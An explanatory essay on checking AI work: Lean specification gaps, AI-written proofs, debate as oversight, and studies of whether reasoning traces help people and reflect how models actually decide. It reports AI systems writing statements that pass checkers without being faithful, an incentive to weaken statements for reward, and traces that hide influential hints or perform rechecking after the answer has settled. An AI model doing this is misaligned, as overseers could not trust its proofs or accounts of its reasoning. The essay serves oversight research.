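A proof assistant's kernel can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Researchers call this the specification problem.

If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which Cornish and colleagues gave an AI a false version of this step, with 51 as the result, and asked it to translate the step into Lean. The AI produced a statement equivalent to this:

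if x is a natural number and 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

No natural number satisfies the condition, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, an "if" statement with an impossible condition is true whatever follows it, so Lean will accept a proof. Someone who heard only that Lean had checked the step would believe that the answer was 51. If the AI had let x be any real number, the statement would have been false and Lean would have rejected any proof of it.

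Other mistakes are discovered when someone attempts the proof. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but does not exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, and anyone who tried to prove it would fail. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove, and an AI rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to make them.

Such errors are common when AI writes the statement. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, cite a study in which Lean could process 89.5% of the graduate-level statements an AI agent wrote, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. People can overstate results too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the website's own claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

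A person can sometimes check that a formal statement means what it should by reading a few lines of Lean, but a statement may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. According to the Xena Project, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, an algebra theorem with a famously long proof, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. The project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that an AI managed to prove the theorem, since a wrong definition could easily have made the formal statement false.

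A paper and its Lean code sometimes cover different things. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers along with formal proofs, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Xena Project counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

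### What Lean checked about matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ multiplications, which is a trillion when n is 10,000. Better methods reduce the power of n, and the smallest power that any method can approach as n grows is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. By 2024 mathematicians had shown that it was at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that it is exactly 9/4.

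*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) compares the 111-page manuscript with its Lean statement, which is short enough to read. The statement defines a method as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one unit. The method must give the exact product for every pair of matrices. The theorem is that, under these definitions, the exponent equals 9/4 over every field (a number system with the usual four operations).

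The Lean statement doesn't allow methods to divide, but the manuscript's theorem does. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that methods can do without division in any infinite field. The manuscript also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for matrices of size n, which is 500 million for n = 10,000. Lean has not checked that minimum, so readers have to rely on the written argument for it.

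Maier noted on 30 November that nobody outside OpenAI had reported running the check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that Go Check Yourself had run it by 5 December. Two kernels accepted the proof, which used only the three standard axioms.

Mathematicians had already worked through half of the result, the method that reaches exponent 9/4, by older means. After OpenAI published the method in October, several researchers found their own proofs of it, and Shpilka (2026) explained it for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The Lean check of the other half, that no method can do better, gives good grounds for believing it before anyone fully understands why it is true.

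### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, turned such tests into proofs for 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

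EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, which are small test programs that each pass an input to a library. The proofs establish something fuzzing cannot, that on every input under 64 megabytes each program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failure of one of its built-in checks.

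The proofs don't show that the libraries work correctly. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy them. They cover only the parts of each library that the 239 test programs use. They also assume mathematical models of Linux and a RISC-V processor, but most laptops and phones use other processors and so run different compiled code.

Proving things about compiled code avoids a common problem, in which an AI rewrites a program in a mathematical language and then proves something about a version that may differ from the original. Tolmach and Klaus mention a case in which researchers asked Claude to model how a particular database keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned what was essentially the textbook description of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the database.

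There are stronger proofs about software. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what a written specification requires on every input. The proof took experts years of work, much of it spent deciding what the specification should be.

### Tests, citations and second opinions

Most of what people ask of AI has no formal statement to prove, so they have to rely on weaker checks. The usual check for software is to run the program on some inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time.

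A wrong answer may also pass the same test as the right one. The student with the charged ball could test the AI's answer on a simpler case. In the full solution, the field in the cavity is proportional to the distance between the centres of the ball and the cavity, so a cavity in the exact centre should have no field, which symmetry confirms. But the wrong answer, that the field is always zero, also passes this test. A better test is to imagine an off-centre cavity shrinking to almost nothing. The field at its centre should then match the field at that point in a solid ball, which isn't zero, so the wrong answer fails.

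Claims about the world often come with a citation. A reader can quickly check that a cited source exists, but checking that it supports the claim takes longer. An AI might cite a real trial for the claim that a drug reduces deaths when the trial found only shorter hospital stays. Confirming every citation still won't show the reader which contrary studies the AI left out, or whether the cited trial was well conducted.

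A second model can judge almost any text quickly and cheaply. However, Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Suppose a judge accepts a quarter of wrong answers and 95% of right ones. If 80 of an AI's 100 answers are right, the judge will accept 76 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 94% of the accepted answers are right. On harder questions, where only 20 of 100 answers are right, the same judge will accept 19 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

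The judge may do even worse if it shares the first model's misconceptions. Using a judge also weakens the original argument for verification, because people then have to trust the judge instead of the first model.

### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to get reliable judgements from someone who knows less than the AI. Two AI systems, which may be copies of one model, give competing answers to a question. They take turns making short statements to support their own answer and expose faults in the other's. A human judge then picks the winner. In training, each system earns a reward only for winning, so it should learn to make whatever arguments the judge finds most convincing.

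Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one. The first AI gives the total as £500,000, and the second disputes it. The first must then give subtotals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512, and the judge checks that they add up to £500,000. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. The second AI picks a half with a wrong subtotal, and that half is split in the same way. After ten rounds, the judge has checked ten additions, and a single invoice is left to read. If the first AI's figures were right, the invoice will match them and the challenge will fail.

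Irving and colleagues make the general argument with complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require. They consider a judge whose work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle the problems in a class called NP when given a single written proof. A debate between perfect players lets the same judge settle the problems in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger.

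A judge can verify more by watching two opponents compete than by reading a proof, as a board game shows. A written proof that Black can force a win from a complicated position may need to list a reply to every sequence of moves White could make, which could fill more pages than anyone could read. But if two perfect players play the game out from that position, the judge only has to see who wins.

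Real debaters and judges aren't perfect, so the proposal assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, or, as Irving and colleagues put it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This holds in the invoice example because the second AI can always add up the figures and find the false half. It may fail when an argument has many plausible steps and neither AI can tell which one is wrong. The honest AI can then only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a judge has no good reason to believe. The assumption can also fail at the last step, if a false claim sounds simple and its refutation takes an hour to explain. The theorem covers only perfect players, so experiments are needed to find out whether real judges reach better answers after a debate.

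### Reasoning with no accepted checker

There is no check that experts generally accept for reasoning about strategy, ethics, the interpretation of evidence or research judgement. People can still check parts of such reasoning, such as the arithmetic, the quotations and whether the argument contradicts itself, but the conclusion usually depends on more than these parts. A debate might narrow the disagreement, but it would probably end at a claim that the judge has to weigh without being able to test it.

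A company that follows an AI's advice to enter a new market will learn how the venture went, but not what would have happened if it had stayed out. It also makes few such decisions, so it can't average out luck. Ethical advice is also hard to check, because people disagree about what would make an answer right. If an AI advises a family on whether to move a parent into a care home, two thoughtful relatives may disagree about whether the advice was good even if every fact in it is correct.

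Evidence also usually needs interpretation. Two doctors can agree on every number in a drug trial of people in their fifties but disagree about whether the drug will help an 85-year-old with kidney disease. A program can repeat the trial's calculations, but deciding how far the result applies to other people requires medical judgement.

Research judgement includes deciding which problems are worth years of work, and even mathematics has no checker for that. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but cannot measure its importance. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October collection appears to solve 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had chosen those 500.

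## Does seeing the reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Seeing an AI's reasoning may help people judge its answers, since wrong answers will tend to come with steps that look wrong. People would then accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But the reasoning may only persuade them, in which case they would accept more of both. Advocates of visible reasoning expect the first result, and critics expect the second.

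Suppose people who see only the AI's answers accept 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Informative reasoning might change these figures to 75% and 35%, and persuasive reasoning to 75% and 65%. When half of the answers are wrong, as in several of these experiments, a simple formula combines the two acceptance rates:

share of correct judgements = 50% + (right answers accepted − wrong answers accepted) / 2

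In the example, people judge 55% of answers correctly without reasoning, 70% with informative reasoning and still 55% with persuasive reasoning.

Early experiments with classifiers mostly found that explanations persuaded people to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answer questions from law-school entrance tests. Each group had about 100 people, and everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Adding an explanation of the answer did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. When the AI was wrong, people with an explanation did worse on the beer reviews and law-school questions, and slightly better on the book reviews.

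For the reviews, these explanations were mostly highlighted phrases. A language model can write out a whole argument, which gives people more to check but may also convince them more easily.

### Exam problems that most participants could not solve

Palod and colleagues tested such arguments on exam problems, with 25 people in each of five groups. Four of each person's eight problems were the same for everyone, which limits how much differences in difficulty could affect the comparison. The results were:

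| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 46% | 53% |
| Full trace | 75% | 46% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 49% | 58% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 42% | 58% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The share of wrong answers rejected is 100% minus the published share accepted. Another table in the paper implies slightly different figures of 47% for people who saw only the answer and 45% for those who saw a trace.

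Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this conclusion about traces. In their main results, people who saw traces and people who saw two-sided explanations both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. Half of the answers were wrong, so both groups accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 6 points for people who saw only the answer.

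Signal detection theory gives nearly the same result. On its usual scale, where 0 means people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the acceptance rates give 0.57 for traces, 0.54 for two-sided explanations and 0.16 for answers alone. Traces also had little effect on how many wrong answers people accepted, whereas reasoning that was merely persuasive should have raised that number.

People with two-sided explanations accepted answers less readily than people with traces. That caution is better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But if the AI were right nine times out of ten and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those with traces would judge 72% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for those with two-sided explanations.

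Palod and colleagues tested each of the other groups only against the two-sided group. People who saw two-sided explanations judged more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). However, the raw difference between these groups was 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 17, which includes zero. People also accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones (p = 0.017). Two-sided explanations and traces did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.933) or in wrong answers accepted (p = 0.139).

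The paper reports no significance test comparing traces with answers alone, and the claim about traces depends on that comparison. The trace group was as accurate as the two-sided group, so it would probably have done about as well in such a test.

Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so two groups' rejection rates would have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The difference between traces and two-sided explanations was 7 points, and reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 200 people per group. The experiment suggests that seeing some reasoning helps a little, but it is too small to rank the different kinds of reasoning.

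Participants also said whether they had found the reasoning helpful. The published percentages imply these counts for people who saw traces:

| Opinion of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, but did much better when they found it unhelpful. A trace may therefore be most useful when something in it bothers the reader. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

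### Finding a faulty step

For reasoning to expose a wrong answer, readers usually have to notice a faulty step. Lim and colleagues tested this with 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers kept only problems that it got right in all six. They then planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Participants had to pick out the faulty step or say that there was none:

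| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

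The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them check reasoning.

The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. Only 13 people preferred the plan, while 11 preferred plain steps. The false-alarm rates are consistent with about 2 false alarms in 26 judgements for plain steps and 5 in 24 for a series of smaller problems, a difference of three judgements. The difference in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance, since the percentages are consistent with people locating about 21 of 22 errors with plain steps and 12 of 21 with a plan. But some planted errors may have been easier to see in one format than in another.

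Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If readers can't tell which steps matter, they may spend their effort checking the wrong ones.

### Judging the reasoning by its conclusion

People may be less critical of reasoning when they like its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a moral situation in a picture and a short text, with an AI's verdict and reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the AI to make similar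 judgements.

Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of the sound explanations. Missing steps seem to be common in unaltered reasoning too. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check such reasoning from six models and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations, depending on the model. People who see only a summary of the reasoning may also have trouble noticing missing steps.

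Participants who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29). Among people who read flawed reasoning, agreement averaged 3.30 on a seven-point scale for those who noticed an error and 4.08 for those who missed it, close to the 4.21 for sound reasoning.

This fits the idea that people overlook flaws in arguments for conclusions they like, but Park and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that agreement reduces attention. Participants rated their agreement after looking for errors, so noticing an error may have lowered their agreement instead.

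Confident wording also made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 40.5% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "definitely", compared with 47% when the wording was neutral. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so confident wording may have made people less willing to object to any explanation, rather than worse at spotting flaws.

Another experiment offers some evidence against the idea that people mainly care about the conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. In 40% of choices, people wanted to ask the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the decision those values did not favour. They chose each of the other two advisers less often, though both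 recommended the favoured decision. However, the researchers inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so some people may have preferred the other option. Wanting to ask an adviser also doesn't mean accepting its advice.

### Sources, contradictions and evidence

An explanation gives the AI's own argument, while a source lets people check the facts elsewhere. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the two with 308 people and factual questions such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers, with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither:

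| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answer did worse than chance at telling whether it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Adding explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers, which is mostly what critics predict. Sources without explanations led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

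People clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, though, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain this difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the ones an AI provides.

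Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of the continent's people in Brazil. People still accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. With only three such explanations, other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

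In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to access. They asked 208 people to imagine working as fact-checkers and to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's confidence and could open two documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

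Overall, people used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed either rate. In two of the three groups, more people said they had based their decisions on the evidence than on any other single source. People who saw explanations of uncertainty mentioned the evidence and the explanation about equally often.

The 37-percentage-point gap between right and wrong verdicts is much larger than the gap in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But the tasks were different, and Warren and colleagues gave everyone access to the evidence, so their experiment cannot show how much of the gap was due to that access.

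### Larger gains in a meta-analysis

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with generative AI, seems to favour explanations. It found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This association doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gains, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Suppose AI help raises scores by 10 points in decision tasks and 2 points in writing tasks, and explanations have no effect. If 80% of the experiments with explanations involve decisions but only 30% of the others do, the average gains will be 8.4 and 4.4 points, and explanations will appear to add 4 points.

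Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were, and that it helped workers recruited from online platforms less than it helped other participants. The researchers tested each feature separately, so they could not isolate its effect from the others, and they did not correct for the number of tests. They describe these analyses as a source of ideas for experiments.

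Even if explanations did cause the larger gains, they may have done so by persuading people to accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the acceptance rates that Kim and colleagues found would mean that people were right 58% of the time when they saw only its answers and 66% of the time when they also saw an explanation. They would gain 8 points while catching fewer of the AI's mistakes. A meta-analysis of overall performance can't distinguish this kind of gain from one that comes from better judgement.

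### Why the results differ

Reasoning helped in some experiments and not in others, possibly depending on whether it presented both sides, how much the reader already knew and how hard it was to check.

Presenting both sides seems mainly to make people more cautious. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the AI's two most likely answers led people to agree with it less when it was unsure, but did not significantly change overall accuracy compared with one-sided explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people on logic questions and numerical estimates. The researchers tried three other ways of encouraging caution: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some cases but generally did not improve appropriate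 reliance.

There is some evidence that prior knowledge matters. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the answer to each problem, might solve it with more time or could not solve it. The groups judged these shares of answers correctly:

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Full trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
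| One-sided explanation | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Two-sided explanation | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who already knew the answer did best without any explanation. One-sided explanations were associated with a gain of 14 percentage points among people who thought they might solve the problem, but only about 5 points among those who could not. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that readers need enough knowledge to recognise a correct solution. But traces helped people who could not solve the problem almost as much as those who might. These figures are only suggestive, because splitting 25 people's judgements into three groups leaves very few in some of them.

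The effort required for checking explains the widest range of results. People found contradictions, which are visible on the page, much more often than missing steps, which they had to reconstruct. Kim and colleagues' participants rarely followed links, but nearly two-thirds of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both documents for every claim when the documents were in the same window. The strongest evidence comes from the maze experiments in which Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard the task was and how much an explanation simplified checking. Prior knowledge probably matters partly for the same reason, since a physicist can check in seconds a step that would take a student an hour.

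Warren and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation can also save people work without improving their judgement. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those shown an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those shown an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Yet all three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

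## Is the displayed reasoning what produced the answer?

An argument can be readable and correct even if it didn't produce the answer it supports. The AI system that answered the student's question may have worked out the field by overlapping two charged balls, or it may have recalled the result from a textbook and written a derivation to match. By Fok and Weld's argument, the difference hardly matters for this one answer.

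The difference matters if the student then asks about a cube-shaped cavity. Inside a uniformly charged ball, the field grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, which is why the two fields add up to a uniform one. Inside a charged cube it doesn't, so the field in the new cavity varies from place to place. A system that really used the argument on the page would probably get this right. A system that had memorised "the field in the cavity is uniform" might repeat it here, and the student could not have foreseen that error from the first page.

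Researchers can't look up what caused an answer, so they change the question or the written steps and infer the cause from how the answer changes.

### Adding a hint to the question

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing clues, such as a supposed expert's opinion, to questions and found that models followed the clues without mentioning them in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

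Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
3. If it switches to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

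The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 75% of the time, almost twice its rate in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap partly to this experiment's more explicit hints and looser definition of acknowledgement, so these percentages depend on the test as well as the model.

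Young also scored the traces by a second method, which searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to three other models. The two methods gave these rates of acknowledgement:

| Source of the hint | Claude's judgement | Word search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| An answer the model supposedly gave before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
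| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. A trace that mentions the opinion passes the word search even if it then gives other reasons for the answer. Neither method accounts for a model that is unsure of its answer and switches to the hinted option by chance. Its trace could then be accurate without mentioning the hint.

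People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. A rough word search found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the traces but 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it could also arise because a short answer leaves out most of what is in a trace and nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them.

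### Whether an omission makes the account false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. A model's computation is spread across many layers, and a page of sentences has to leave out most of it. Suppose someone describes their symptoms to an AI system and adds that a relative thinks it is flu. The system answers "flu" and cites the fever and sudden onset. Both may have contributed to the answer, even if the system would have answered differently without the relative's remark. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the related possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many steps without appearing in any of them.

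To test their objection, Zaman and Srivastava took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. With small open models, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their comparisons, and in 60% in one.

They also measured how often a model mentions the hint at least once in several attempts. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the figure for the professor's opinion reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that single traces are incomplete, but chance alone would produce a similar one. If each trace has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is:

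1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%

A user who reads only one trace would still miss the hint 90% of the time. There was little increase for two less conspicuous kinds of hint, which would also happen by chance if almost no trace mentions them.

Their best evidence comes from pairing the original question, without the hint, with a trace the model had written after seeing the hint. The trace never mentioned the hint, yet it made the hinted answer more likely. So it helped produce the answer but left out where the answer came from. By Barez and colleagues' definition, the trace still isn't faithful, because it omits a factor that mattered. The omission also matters in practice, because the person with the fever can't tell that the system would have answered differently without the relative's remark, and may trust its next diagnosis too much.

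Zaman and Srivastava used a model to detect mentions of a hint, but it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. Their main results held when they kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve. They work only when a hint changes the answer, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this is increasingly uncommon. If a model ignored every hint, the tests could not show whether its reasoning was faithful.

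### Cutting and altering the steps

Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed several ways to do this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one of their problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning and let it continue. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written step had clearly influenced the answer.

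They also cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on school science questions, because the model could answer most of those without reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording it made little difference. Where reasoning helped, its meaning seems to have mattered more than its length or exact wording.

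Today's reasoning models write much longer traces, and their answers often stop changing well before the end. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces short after each sentence in three open models, using only cases where reasoning had made a large difference. The model usually shifted to its final answer within a single sentence, which came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace in Gemma 4, depending on the type of problem, and 43% to 68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b.

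After that point the traces still contained expressions of doubt and rechecking, which could reassure a reader that the system had verified its work. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the rechecking was empty, because a real check of a right answer would also leave it unchanged. But Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in these shares of cases:

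| Numbers altered | Before the answer settled | After the answer settled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later steps had some influence, but much less than the earlier ones. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the model could still use the intact early steps when the later ones contained errors, but had no later steps to use when the early ones did.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same pattern inside nine open models. They used each model's internal activations to estimate when it had settled on the right answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two agreed at 62% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the trace continued after the answer had settled and did not affect it. This measures timing, so a teacher who knows the answer before writing out a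 solution would also do badly on it, even though the solution could still be the reason the teacher believes the answer.

### Finding the steps that mattered

Even when some of the steps did produce the answer, a reader may be unable to tell which ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching its final answer:

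importance = chance of that answer after the step − chance before the step

They estimated each chance by having the model continue 50 times from the same point. In one geometry solution, the model raised two doubts that look equally important on the page. It first wondered whether it had misread the problem, which changed nothing. Later it wondered whether the coordinates of point A were wrong, which led it to find a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

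Only about 2% of the steps in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, were important, meaning that they clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues then trained other language models to find these steps from the text. Of the 0.5% of steps that each of these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions that ended in a right answer.

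Du and colleagues did not test people, but people may not do much better, since participants in Lim and colleagues' study often disagreed about which steps mattered. The measure also differs from what a reader might mean by "important", because a step can be essential to the logic and still score zero if the model was certain to reach the same answer anyway.

A trace can pass the hint test without contributing to the answer. Du and colleagues gave 100 accounts of personal disputes to Qwen3-1.7B and asked it who was in the wrong. The share of traces with at least one important step fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with one, because the model had usually settled on an answer before it began to reason. In the other 85% of traces with a hint, no step made a difference, including any that mentioned the hint.

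### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues test faithfulness in a way that is closer to the student's problem with the cube-shaped cavity. If an explanation describes how a model really decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets:

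1. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and a similar question in which one or two details differ, such as the patient's age. It predicts how the first model will answer the new question.
3. The predictor makes another prediction after seeing the explanation.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

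Five predictors did this for every pair, and Mayne and colleagues averaged their accuracy. Some models are easy to predict even without explanations, which leaves less room for improvement. The researchers therefore divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean explanations made every prediction right, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions less accurate.

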